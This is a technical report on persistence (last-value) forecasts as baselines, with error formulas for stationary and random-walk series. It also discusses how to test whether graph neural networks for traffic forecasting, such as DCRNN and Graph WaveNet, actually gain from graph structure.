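# Persistence baselines in forecasting, and how to test whether a model uses graph structure

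## Repeating the last value, and forecasting on a graph

A persistence forecast is the prediction that a quantity will keep its last observed value. If a road sensor has just recorded 61 miles per hour, the persistence forecast is 61 for five minutes from now and for an hour from now. Statisticians also call it the naive, no-change or random-walk forecast. It has no parameters to train, so forecasters in weather, economics and retail use it as a baseline that any more elaborate method should beat. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts in use across several businesses were no better than a persistence forecast.

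A graph neural network (GNN) takes far more effort than repeating the last value. It is a neural network for linked items, such as sensors along a motorway, neighbouring regions or users of a website. It forecasts each item from that item's data and the data of the items linked to it. This could help on a road, where a jam at one sensor often reaches the next a few minutes later. Only measurement can show how much, if at all, a GNN improves on repeating the last value, and how much of any improvement comes from the links.

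### Three forecasts that need no training

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, y(1), y(2), …, y(T), usually at equal intervals. The horizon, h, is the number of steps ahead that a forecast looks. Writing ŷ(T+h) for the forecast of the value h steps after the last observation, persistence is simply

ŷ(T+h) = y(T) for every h.

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour yesterday or the same month last year. For a cycle of m steps and a horizon no longer than m, the forecast is ŷ(T+h) = y(T+h−m). For longer horizons, it repeats the most recent observed value from the same point in the cycle. The historical average forecasts the mean of all past readings or, more usefully, of past readings at the same time of day or week. Weather forecasters call this climatology.

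An invented series shows how the three differ. A small town's electricity demand, in megawatts, at 6 a.m., noon, 6 p.m. and midnight is 20, 24, 30 and 26 on the first day and 24, 28, 34 and 30 on the second. At midnight on the second day, a forecaster predicts the third day's demand, which turns out to be 31, 33, 38 and 32.

| | 6 a.m. (h=1) | noon (h=2) | 6 p.m. (h=3) | midnight (h=4) | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
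|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 31 | 33 | 38 | 32 | | |
| Persistence | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3.5 | 19.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 24 | 28 | 34 | 30 | 4.5 | 23.5 |
| Historical average, all readings | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 6.5 | 49.5 |
| Historical average, same time of day | 22 | 26 | 32 | 28 | 6.5 | 45.5 |

Persistence is closest at the first two horizons because demand is rising from day to day and the last reading is the most recent measure of its level. By the evening peak, persistence is off by 8 megawatts, and yesterday's evening reading is a better forecast. At h=4, persistence and the seasonal naive forecast are the same, because the last reading is one full cycle before the target.

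The two right-hand columns show the usual error measures. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the residuals (observed value minus forecast), ignoring sign, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares. Many papers report the square root of the MSE, the RMSE, which is in the units of the data. Squaring gives large misses more weight. In the persistence row, the 6 p.m. miss accounts for 8 of the 14 megawatts of absolute error, but 64 of the 78 units of squared error. The choice of measure can matter when two methods are close. Here, the two versions of the historical average tie on one measure but not the other.

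Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos describe these methods in *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*. They treat the methods as benchmarks and say that a new method is not worth considering if it cannot beat them.

Which of them is hardest to beat depends largely on autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own past. With ȳ for the mean of the series, the autocorrelation at lag h is

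ρ(h) = Σ (y(t) − ȳ)(y(t−h) − ȳ) / Σ (y(t) − ȳ)²,

where the upper sum runs from t = h+1 to T and the lower one over the whole series. A value near 1 means that readings h steps apart tend to lie on the same side of the mean and at a similar distance from it. The textbook's section on *Autocorrelation* works through Australia's quarterly beer production, for which ρ is about −0.10 at a lag of one quarter, −0.66 at two and 0.87 at four. Last quarter's output is thus almost no guide to the next quarter's, while the same quarter a year ago is a very good one. Traffic speed at five-minute intervals is a different kind of series. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, found strong autocorrelation in the standard traffic datasets at every lag they examined, up to three hours.

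### Many series and the links between them

A spatio-temporal forecasting task has N nodes, each with its own time series, and edges that link some pairs of nodes. An N-by-N adjacency matrix A records the edges. Its entry for nodes i and j is the weight of the edge between them, or zero if there is none. At each time step, the model receives A and an input window, which is the last dozen or so readings at every node. It then forecasts every node's value at a set of horizons. With 207 sensors and 12 horizons, that is 2,484 predicted values per time step.

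In this report, an own-history model is one that forecasts each node from that node's past alone. Such a model can still use parameter sharing, a single set of learned weights for all the nodes, and so train on all the series together. But it can't use information from neighbouring nodes. One large model that takes all N series as input can, but it has so many inputs that it easily picks up chance correlations. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023) presents the graph as a way to avoid both problems, by sharing the weights and letting each node draw only on its neighbours.

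The drawing-on-neighbours happens in a step called message passing. In matrix form, a common version is

H = σ(XW₁ + ÂXW₂).

X has one row per node, containing that node's current features (initially its recent readings). Â is the adjacency matrix, rescaled here so that each row sums to 1, with zeros on the diagonal. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights shared by all nodes, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The own-value term, XW₁, transforms each node's features without using any other node's. In the second term, ÂX replaces each node's features with a weighted average of its neighbours' features, which W₂ then transforms. The output, H, has one row of new features per node. Applying a second layer to H brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours.

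If a sensor reads 60 miles per hour and its two equally weighted neighbours read 30 and 40, the neighbour average is 35. With one feature per node, W₁ and W₂ are single numbers. If training gives W₁ = 0.8 and W₂ = 0.2, the output is 48 + 7 = 55, a forecast that the slowdown will reach the sensor. If training gives W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0, the model doesn't use the graph and its output is 60, the same as the persistence forecast.

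Some GNNs merge the two terms. An older and very common layer, H = σ(ÃXW), links each node to itself and treats it as one of its own neighbours. In the example, the sensor's own reading then has a weight of one third and the average is 43.3. No choice of W can change that weighting, because W scales all the readings alike. Martin and colleagues generated artificial data on 50 nodes in which each value depended on the node's own last value and on its neighbours' values from up to ten steps back. As that delay grew, models with a separate path for the node's own value performed clearly better. All but one of the models that merged the two terms did worse than ARIMA, a classical linear method that used only each node's own past.

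### How DCRNN and Graph WaveNet handle time

Message passing mixes information across nodes, but a forecasting model also has to process the sequence of readings. Two models that researchers often revisit in later work do this in different ways.

*Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) introduced DCRNN. Its message-passing step, diffusion convolution, treats influence as spreading along the roads like a random walk. The step adds up several terms, each with its own learned weight: the node's own value, an average over the nodes one link away, an average over those two links away, and so on. Each direction of travel along the edges has its own set of terms, so upstream and downstream traffic can have different effects.

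DCRNN places this operation inside a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. Two gates control how much of the old memory enters the new candidate memory and how much of it survives unchanged. An ordinary GRU computes the gates by multiplying the current input and the memory by weight matrices. DCRNN replaces those multiplications with diffusion convolution, so the neighbours' data affects every gate at every time step. One stack of these units, the encoder, processes the input window and passes its final memory to a second stack, the decoder. The decoder produces the forecasts one at a time, using each as input for the next. Early in training it mostly receives the true values instead, but their share gradually falls towards zero so that the model learns to forecast from its own imperfect outputs.

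Graph WaveNet has no such loop. *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) builds the temporal part from a stack of convolutions, which are weighted sums over a few past readings at a fixed spacing. The spacing alternates between one and two steps across eight layers, which together cover the whole input window. Each layer has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, that controls how much passes through. Each temporal convolution feeds a graph convolution, and the model outputs all the horizons at once.

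The larger novelty was in the graph. DCRNN uses a given graph, which Li and colleagues built from road distances. The weight between two sensors is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the road distance between them and σ is the standard deviation of all such distances. Pairs farther apart than a cut-off get a weight of zero. Wu and colleagues objected that a given graph can link nodes that don't depend on each other and miss links between nodes that do. Their model learns a second matrix during training. Each sensor gets two lists of ten numbers, initially random, one for it as a source of influence and one for it as a target. To calculate the weight between two sensors, the model takes the dot product of one's source list and the other's target list, sets negative products to zero, and applies the softmax function to each row so that it sums to 1. Because softmax turns a zero into a small positive weight,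 the matrix links every sensor, at least weakly, to itself and every other sensor.

Graph WaveNet can use this matrix alongside the road graph or on its own. Among later models, AGCRN does not use the given graph, and DGCRN generates a new graph at each time step, according to the related-work survey in *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026). A graph can also be computed from the training data beforehand, for example by linking each node to the five others whose changes correlate best with its own.

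### METR-LA and PEMS-BAY

Li and colleagues tested DCRNN on two collections of traffic speeds that have since become standard. METR-LA comes from 207 detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County and covers March to June 2012, with 34,272 time steps, or 119 days. PEMS-BAY comes from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, part of the California transport agency's measurement system, and covers the first half of 2017. Its 52,116 time steps amount to 181 days, which fits the six months Li and colleagues describe but not the end date they give, 31 May. The road graphs have 1,515 edges for METR-LA and 2,369 for PEMS-BAY, a little over seven per sensor in both cases.

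Each reading is the speed over a five-minute interval. The usual task is to forecast the next hour (12 steps) from the last hour of readings at all sensors (also 12 steps). The first 70 per cent of the period is used for training, the next 10 per cent for choosing settings and the final 20 per cent for testing. Papers commonly report the errors at 15, 30 and 60 minutes (horizons 3, 6 and 12).

### Two separate questions

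We can test whether a model beats repeating the last value by comparing its errors with those of the persistence forecast at each horizon, on the same test data. The persistence forecast takes only a few lines of code, but neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues included it among their baselines. Li and colleagues did include a historical average, which is the mean of the values at the same time on the same weekday over the previous four weeks and uses no data from the current day.

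The right baseline for testing whether neighbours' data improves a model's forecasts is a model of similar power that uses only each node's own history, not persistence. Wu and colleagues state as a basic assumption of the field that a node's future depends on its neighbours' past as well as its own, and Cini and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit in their framework. Maru, Han and Mamidala (2026) treat this assumption as a hypothesis to test in *How Much Graph Is Too Much?*

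A model can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the nodes are unrelated and each drifts halfway back to its own mean at every step. For a node 10 units above its mean, persistence forecasts 10 above at the next step, but the best forecast is 5 above. Training a GNN on such data will give W₁ = 0.5 and W₂ close to zero, and the GNN will beat persistence by a wide margin. All of the gain comes from the own-value term, so an own-history model would have done just as well. Conversely, neighbours may improve a model that is otherwise so poorly fitted that it still does worse than persistence.

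Real series tend to move together, which complicates the second test. In monthly unemployment rates for the US states, Maru and colleagues found that a single common component accounts for 93 per cent of the variation. A state's neighbours therefore follow the national trend, and averaging over them may well improve a forecast. But distant states follow the same trend, and in Maru and colleagues' experiments a graph linking each state to randomly chosen others did about as well as one built from state borders.

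## How error grows with the horizon, and when the last value is the best forecast

For a stationary series, meaning one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time, we can derive exactly how the error of persistence at each horizon h depends on the autocorrelation ρ(h).

### Error formulas for a stationary series

Let μ be the mean of the series and γ its variance. Consider forecasts that start from the mean and add some fraction b of the last value's distance from it:

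ŷ(T+h) = μ + b(y(T) − μ).

With b = 1 this is persistence, and with b = 0 it is the historical average. The last value and the target each have variance γ, and their covariance is γρ(h), so the mean squared error is

γ(1 − 2bρ(h) + b²).

Persistence sets b to 1 and has an error of 2γ(1 − ρ(h)). The historical average sets b to 0 and has an error of γ at every horizon. The lowest error that any linear forecast from the last value can reach is γ(1 − ρ(h)²), when b equals ρ(h).

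Persistence has a small error while ρ(h) is close to 1. Its error reaches γ when ρ(h) falls to 0.5, and beyond that the historical average is the better forecast. If the autocorrelation decays to zero, the error of persistence levels off at 2γ. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm describe this limit as the mean squared difference between two randomly chosen weather states in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere* (1994). In RMSE, the limit is √2 times the error of the historical average, a ratio that *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) also gives for weather forecasts.

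The gap between persistence and the best linear forecast is γ(1 − ρ(h))². As a share of persistence's own error, that is

(1 − ρ(h))/2.

Reweighting the last value optimally reduces persistence's squared error by 0.5 per cent when ρ(h) is 0.99 and by 25 per cent when ρ(h) is 0.5.

Brain recordings show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) forecast activity in the mouse cortex up to two seconds ahead. The error of persistence kept rising with the horizon, while the errors of a linear autoregression and a neural network levelled off near the error of using the average of past activity as the forecast.

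### A worked example

The simplest series with this behaviour is a first-order autoregression:

y(t) − μ = φ(y(t−1) − μ) + ε(t).

At each step the series keeps a fraction φ of its distance from the mean and receives a random shock ε(t) that nothing in its past predicts. Its autocorrelation is ρ(h) = φʰ. With φ = 0.98, the formulas give these squared errors, in units of γ:

| Horizon h | ρ(h) | Persistence | Historical average | Best linear forecast | Largest saving over persistence |
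|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.118 | 1 | 0.114 | 2.9% |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.228 | 1 | 0.215 | 5.7% |
| 12 | 0.785 | 0.431 | 1 | 0.384 | 10.8% |
| 34 | 0.503 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.747 | 24.8% |
| 60 | 0.298 | 1.405 | 1 | 0.911 | 35.1% |

At one step, persistence is within 1 per cent of the best possible own-history forecast. Errors in estimating φ and μ from past data can cancel out an improvement that small. At twelve steps, the best possible forecast reduces the squared error by 10.8 per cent, but the RMSE by only 5.5 per cent. Persistence becomes worse than the historical average after about 34 steps. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm give the general formula for this crossing point as ln 2 / ln(1/φ). It comes to 3.1 steps for φ = 0.8 and 0.6 steps for φ = 0.3, so when φ = 0.3 the historical average is better from the first step.

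In a first-order autoregression, older readings don't improve a forecast that already uses the last one. The fifth column is therefore a lower bound for any model that uses only the series' own history, however large the model is. A model can get below it only with information from outside the series, such as a neighbour's reading that helps predict the next shock. On such data, a GNN that cut persistence's squared error by 10 per cent at h = 12 would still do slightly worse than a forecast that multiplies each node's last distance from its mean by 0.785.

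The averages in the table also hide a large difference between ordinary and extreme starting points. For a last value k standard deviations from the mean, Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm derive an expected squared error for persistence of

γ[k²(1 − ρ(h))² + 1 − ρ(h)²].

The term with k² is the systematic part of the error, which arises because persistence does not account for the series' return to its mean. The rest comes from shocks after the forecast. At h = 12 in the example, a persistence forecast made when the series is at its mean has an error of 0.384γ, the same as the best forecast. One made when the series is three standard deviations from its mean has an error of 0.801γ, more than twice that of the best forecast. A model can therefore improve greatly on persistence after unusual readings but only modestly over a whole test set.

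### The random walk

If φ is exactly 1, the series has no mean to return to. It becomes a random walk, y(t) = y(t−1) + ε(t), in which each value is the last one plus an unpredictable shock of variance σ². After h steps, the change is the sum of h independent shocks. Its expected value is zero, so at every horizon the last observation has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast that uses only the series' own past.

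For a random walk, the mean squared error of persistence is hσ², so the RMSE grows without limit as the square root of h. Quadrupling the horizon doubles the RMSE. The earlier formulas don't apply, because a random walk has no fixed variance γ, and the historical average can end up arbitrarily far from the current value.

Over a short stretch, a random walk is hard to tell from a slowly reverting series. In the autoregression with φ = 0.98, γ is about 25.3σ², so the error of persistence is 1.01σ² at one step and 10.9σ² at twelve, compared with σ² and 12σ² for the random walk. The difference becomes clear only at longer horizons. At 34 steps, the error is 25.1σ² for the autoregression and 34σ² for the random walk. A forecaster who wrongly treats the reverting series as a random walk therefore loses very little accuracy at short horizons.

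### Trends and cycles

A steady trend adds an error to the persistence forecast that grows with the horizon. If a random walk also drifts by δ per step, the forecast misses all of the drift, and its expected squared error at h steps is hσ² + h²δ². With σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, drift accounts for 1 per cent of this error at one step and half of it at a hundred. Adding hδ to the last value removes the error due to drift.

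In a series with a cycle, the error of persistence rises and falls as the horizon grows. Australia's quarterly beer production has autocorrelations of −0.10, −0.66 and 0.87 at lags of one, two and four quarters, so the formula gives squared errors of about 2.2γ, 3.3γ and 0.26γ. At two quarters, the squared error is more than three times that of the historical average, because a high quarter tends to be followed by a low one two quarters later. At four quarters, the last value is also the seasonal naive forecast, and its squared error is about a quarter of the historical average's.

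When a cycle is too irregular for the seasonal naive forecast, the current direction of movement helps. Griffies and Bryan (1995), in *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model*, compared a first-order autoregression in continuous time with a damped oscillation sustained by random shocks. For the autoregression, with a correlation time of five years, the squared error of persistence reached half the variance of the series after 1.4 years. The error of the best forecast reached that level only slightly later, after 1.7 years. For an oscillation with a period of 33 years and a decay time of 10 years, persistence reached it after 4.4 years and the best forecast after 7.2 years.

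The best forecast of the oscillation uses both its current value and its current rate of change, so it can predict that a departure from the mean will grow before it shrinks. Multiplying the last departure by a factor below 1 can't predict that growth. One year ahead, the best forecast's squared error is about an eighth of persistence's, according to Griffies and Bryan's formulas. The autocorrelation at that horizon is about 0.98, the same as in the worked example, so reweighting the last value would reduce persistence's squared error by less than 1 per cent. High autocorrelation therefore limits what a forecaster can gain by reweighting the last value, but it doesn't prove that persistence is close to optimal, because earlier readings may contain much more information.

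### Damped persistence

The forecast with b = ρ(h) is called damped persistence. Written as a weighted average, it is

ŷ(T+h) = ρ(h)y(T) + (1 − ρ(h))μ.

The mix of persistence and the historical average starts close to the last value and moves towards the long-run mean as the horizon lengthens. It improves most on the better of the two where their errors are equal. This happens at ρ(h) = 0.5, where both have an error of γ and the mix has an error of 0.75γ.

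Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted that this result was already about 30 years old in meteorology but had done surprisingly little to change how forecasters judged their work. The combination is more accurate than either climatology or persistence alone, so a new method shows a smaller improvement over it.

Some forecasters use it in practice. The seasonal climate forecasts that Barnston and colleagues (2010) describe start with the previous month's departure from normal for sea temperatures outside the tropics, and let it decay with a time constant of three months. That leaves 72 per cent of the departure after one month and 37 per cent after three. For El Niño, which has an irregular cycle, Knaff and Landsea (1997) also used the recent month-to-month trend in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence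 (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*.

In *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) tested damped persistence on hourly sunlight at Ajaccio in Corsica. They forecast the ratio of actual sunlight to the amount expected under a clear sky, which removes most of the daily cycle. One hour ahead, the RMSE was 22.1 per cent of average sunlight for persistence and 21.3 per cent for damped persistence. Five hours ahead, the figures were 52.7 and 33.6 per cent. The gain from damping is small at one hour and large at five, as the formulas predict.

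On mean absolute error, however, persistence was better at one hour (11.9 against 13.9 per cent) and at two hours. The weight ρ(h) minimises squared error, so it mainly reduces large errors. When the sky stays clear for hours, repeating the last ratio is almost exactly right, and any pull towards the mean makes the forecast slightly worse. This probably explains why persistence did better on absolute error, and it means that a paper's choice of error measure can decide whether damping appears to help.

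### Noise in the last reading

So far we have assumed that the last value is exact. Real sensors add measurement noise, and persistence carries the noise in the last reading forward to every horizon. If the noise has variance η² and is independent from one reading to the next, the squared error of persistence rises by 2η². Half of that increase comes from noise in the target reading, which no forecast can avoid, and the other half from noise in the last reading.

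Even slight noise matters at short horizons. In the example with φ = 0.98, noise with a variance of 5 per cent of γ raises the one-step error of persistence from 0.04γ to 0.14γ. At twelve steps, the same noise raises the error from 0.43γ to 0.53γ, a much smaller proportional increase. In simulations in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022), doubling the variance of the measurement error likewise made forecasts worse at short horizons but had no visible effect beyond one year.

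Averaging recent readings reduces the noise, but the average lags behind the current level. In the noisy example, a forecast that repeats the mean of the last two readings has a one-step error of 0.125γ, 11 per cent less than persistence. Averaging three readings is slightly worse, at 0.128γ, because the third is a little out of date. Without noise, averaging two readings raises the one-step error from 0.040γ to 0.050γ. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm also found that, for noise-free series in general, averaging more past values made forecasts worse at short horizons and high autocorrelation.

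Exponential smoothing is a more flexible way to average. It gives the last reading a weight α, the one before it α(1−α), the one before that α(1−α)², and so on. With α = 1, it is persistence. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) smooths annual data on web searches with α at 2/3 and at 1/2. The first setting cuts the variance of independent noise to a half and the second to a third, but both respond more slowly than persistence to real changes.

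For a random walk observed with noise, exponential smoothing with the right α is the best linear forecast. Its squared error is hσ² + (1 + α)η², against hσ² + 2η² for persistence. The best α depends only on the ratio q = σ²/η²:

α = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2.

If the noise variance is ten times the variance of a step, α is 0.27, and smoothing removes 35 per cent of persistence's error at h = 1 and 23 per cent at h = 12. So a trained model that beats persistence at the shortest horizon may only have learned to average each sensor's recent readings. Readings from neighbours can also help average out noise, even when they contain no warning of what will happen next.

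The best number of readings to average also depends on the horizon. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez, 2020) tested this on ten-minute sunlight data from seven stations in Uruguay and southern Brazil. The best number grew with the horizon, and beyond 4 hours and 20 minutes the long-run mean beat any short average. Noise alone would not produce this pattern. A longer average also lies closer to the long-run mean, so using one partly damps the forecast.

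### The sampling interval

"One step ahead" can mean a minute or a year, and the strength of persistence changes accordingly. Suppose the worked example's φ of 0.98 applies to readings five minutes apart. The same underlying process, which in continuous time has an autocorrelation that decays exponentially, gives very different one-step results at other intervals:

| Time between readings | Autocorrelation at one step | Persistence error at one step | Largest saving over persistence |
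|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.996 | 0.008γ | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes | 0.980 | 0.040γ | 1.0% |
| 15 minutes | 0.941 | 0.118γ | 2.9% |
| 1 hour | 0.785 | 0.431γ | 10.8% |
| 1 day | 0.003 | 1.994γ | 49.9% |

The rows all describe the same process. A forecast for an hour from now has the same error whether the hour is one step or sixty. Sampling more often makes each step shorter, so the series has less time to change before the next value. Comparisons between datasets should therefore give the horizon in minutes or days. Smoothing the data beforehand has a similar effect to sampling more often, because filtering out fast fluctuations raises the autocorrelation of what remains, as Griffies and Bryan point out.

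Voyant and colleagues got very different results when they moved from hourly data to 15-minute readings on a tilted surface on the Greek island of Tilos. Persistence had an RMSE of 13.5 per cent at 15 minutes and 116.9 per cent at 150 minutes, compared with 19.3 and 26.0 per cent for damped persistence. The direction fits the table, but the sampling interval can't be the whole explanation. In a stationary series, damping with the correct ρ(h) never increases the squared error, and persistence can't have four times the RMSE of damped persistence unless values that far apart have a strong negative correlation. Some of the daily cycle probably remained in the Tilos data after the clear-sky adjustment.

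Measurement noise limits how much persistence gains from finer sampling. With noise of 5 per cent of γ, its one-step error in the table's first row would be 0.108γ instead of 0.008γ, and nearly all of it would be noise. When readings are a minute apart, a forecaster can also average several of them to reduce the noise, with almost no lag. More frequent readings can therefore make persistence easier to beat on noisy data.

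## Why a trained model can do worse than the last value

A linear model that forecasts a series from its last 12 readings includes persistence as a special case, with a weight of 1 on the last reading and 0 on the other eleven. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data, so the model can't do worse than persistence on those data. It can do worse on new data, either because it fitted chance patterns or because the series has changed. Neural network training can also neglect the shortest horizons, and some graph layers can't pass on a node's last value intact.

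### The cost of estimating coefficients

Suppose that the next value is β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + ε, where the x's are past readings and ε is a shock with variance σ². A forecaster who knew the p coefficients would have a squared error of σ². In practice the coefficients have to come from n past observations, and each estimate is slightly off. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the variance of each estimate is σ² divided by n times the variance of its input. A new forecast multiplies the error in the coefficient by the input, which adds σ²/n to the squared error on average. For all p coefficients together, the squared error is about

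σ²(1 + p/n).

Correlated inputs give the same total, as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones.

In the autoregression with φ = 0.98, σ² is 0.0396γ. Persistence has a one-step error of 0.04γ, about 1 per cent more. A model with 12 coefficients loses that advantage when 12/n is 0.01, so it needs about 1,200 observations to break even. Collecting them takes about four days with a reading every five minutes, but 100 years for a monthly series with the same φ.

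This added error is negligible for a small model trained on a long record. METR-LA has about 24,000 time steps of training data, so fitting 12 coefficients per sensor adds only 0.05 per cent. But a linear model that uses the last 12 readings of all 207 sensors has 2,484 coefficients for each forecast, which add about 10 per cent. The other sensors' readings would have to improve the forecast a great deal to make up for that.

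Leaving out a coefficient can improve forecasts even when its true value isn't zero. If including it would lower the squared error by less than about 1/n, the noise in its estimate adds more error than the extra information removes. If its true value is zero, including it only adds error. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* points out that when a correct model is a special case of a larger one, we should expect the larger model to have a higher squared error on new data.

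Estimation adds even more error for a random walk, where persistence is already the best forecast. Ing and Sin (2006), in *On prediction errors in regression models with nonstationary regressors*, showed that estimating a single coefficient on the last value adds about 2σ²/n to the expected squared error, twice the usual amount. The last value of a random walk tends to lie farther from the starting point than the earlier values used in the estimate, so it magnifies the effect of any error in the coefficient. Persistence avoids this error by fixing the coefficient at 1. With 50 observations, the fitted forecast's expected squared error is about 4 per cent higher than that of persistence.

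The p/n rule doesn't apply to neural networks, which can have more weights than observations and rely on early stopping and similar methods to limit overfitting. Training them on a short series can still make forecasts worse. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) tested whether large forecasting networks, already trained on many other series, improved with further training on the series of interest. This fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights. Across 30 datasets, it reduced the error by more than 5 per cent on three and raised it by more than 5 per cent on eleven. The largest increase, 52 per cent, was on a weekly series with 227 training observations.

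On six of the datasets, a classical method trained on at most 5 per cent of the available data beat the large networks used without fine-tuning. Most of these series were smooth and highly persistent, and the best classical method was always a simple one: the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing or ARIMA. Jerome and Simon noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on other data.

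### A level that has changed

Persistence doesn't use the training data, so it can't be misled by them. Consider the damped forecast μ + ρ(h)(y(T) − μ), and suppose that the true mean has risen by D since training. The forecast still pulls towards the old mean, which adds a systematic error of (1 − ρ(h))D. Its squared error becomes

γ(1 − ρ(h)²) + D²(1 − ρ(h))².

The persistence error stays at 2γ(1 − ρ(h)), because the last reading already includes the shift. The two errors are equal at every horizon when D² = γ. So if the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation of the series, damping towards the old mean gives a larger error than persistence.

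Models built from decision trees have this problem more severely. A regression tree divides the inputs into regions and gives a constant forecast in each one. Gradient boosting adds up many such trees, so its forecast also stays constant once the inputs move beyond the training range. If a town's electricity demand never exceeded 34 megawatts in the training data and has now reached 40, a boosted model trained on past levels will forecast about 34 at most, while persistence will forecast 40.

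Jerome and Simon trained XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on raw levels. They scaled errors so that 1 is the average error of the seasonal naive forecast on the training data. XGBoost averaged 2.43, the worst of the four classical methods, compared with 1.41 for the seasonal naive forecast. They attribute XGBoost's poor result to trends that took the series outside the training range. But a few datasets dominate these averages, and XGBoost was the best classical method on six of the 30 datasets.

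Neural networks can extrapolate, but often badly, and much depends on how researchers prepare the data. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) compared combinations of scaling, differencing and other transformations. Differencing means training on changes instead of levels, which removes the old mean. Models without a built-in transformation were very sensitive to the choice of transformations, whether they shared weights across series or trained on each series separately.

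### One loss for all horizons

Traffic models usually forecast all 12 horizons with one network and train it on the average error. The long horizons dominate that average because their errors are larger. In the autoregression with φ = 0.98, the squared errors of the best forecast over horizons 1 to 12 sum to 2.68γ. The first step contributes 1.5 per cent of this total and the twelfth 14 per cent. With absolute error and normally distributed residuals, these shares are 3.6 and 11 per cent.

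Suppose that a network's squared error at the first step is 20 per cent above the best possible. It is then clearly worse than persistence at that step, but its average squared error over the 12 horizons is only 0.3 per cent higher than it could be. An improvement of that size at the longer horizons would offset the increase. Stopping training when the average validation error stops falling therefore does little to prevent such a result.

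The weighting has no effect on a linear model with its own coefficients for each horizon, because least squares can fit each horizon independently. It matters when the horizons share parameters and the network can't fit all of them equally well. Martin and colleagues avoided the issue in their linear traffic baselines by fitting 12 models per sensor, one for each horizon.

### Averaging a node with its neighbours

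In the older graph layer H = σ(ÃXW), a node's own value enters only as part of an average with its neighbours' values. We can calculate what this costs. Suppose that a sensor and its two neighbours have equal weights, that all three have variance γ, and that each pair has correlation r. Each sensor follows the autoregression with φ = 0.98, and the next shock is independent of all current readings. The best forecast from the three-way average then has a one-step squared error of

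γ(1 − φ²(1 + 2r)/3).

If the sensors are uncorrelated, this comes to 0.68γ, compared with 0.04γ for persistence. Even with r = 0.95, it is 0.072γ, almost 80 per cent more than persistence. The correlation between neighbours must exceed 0.999 for the average to do as well as the sensor's own last reading.

A separate path for the node's own value, like the term XW₁ in the other layer, removes this limit because the network can then weight the node and its neighbours independently. A network with a merged layer may still recover some of the lost information if it has other connections that bypass the averaging. But some architectures can't, and one type of network for changing graphs provably can't represent persistence.

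### Shared weights for nodes that behave differently

Parameter sharing keeps estimation error low, but the nodes may need different weights. Suppose two unrelated nodes have equal variance γ, one with φ = 0.98 and the other with φ = 0.5. The best single coefficient for both is 0.74. On the first node, this coefficient gives a one-step squared error of 0.097γ, more than twice that of persistence. On the second, it gives 0.81γ, compared with γ for persistence. The shared model has a lower average error than persistence, but it is much worse on the node that persistence already forecasts well.

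A more flexible model can share all its weights and still treat the two nodes differently. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) shows that shared and separate models are equally general in principle, and that sharing doesn't require the series to be similar. In the example, 12 readings from the first node would usually form a smooth line and 12 from the second a jagged one. A nonlinear network could learn to recognise each pattern and adjust its forecast. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) argues that longer inputs help a shared model identify which process produced them, much as node-specific weights would.

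Whether this works depends on the data. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) compares networks forecasting 96 steps ahead with and without some series-specific weights. For a standard Transformer, adding these weights lowered the squared error by 14 per cent on 21 weather variables and by 10 per cent on the electricity use of 321 customers, but raised it by 6 per cent on road occupancy at 862 sensors.

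Linear models showed the same contrast. On the weather data, fitting a separate linear model to each variable gave a squared error of 0.144, compared with 0.174 for a single shared model. The separate models had the lowest error of the ten models tested, most of which were neural networks. On the road data, the shared linear model did slightly better. Cini and colleagues point out that a model without series-specific weights can also forecast series that were not in its training data, another advantage of shared weights that these scores don't measure.

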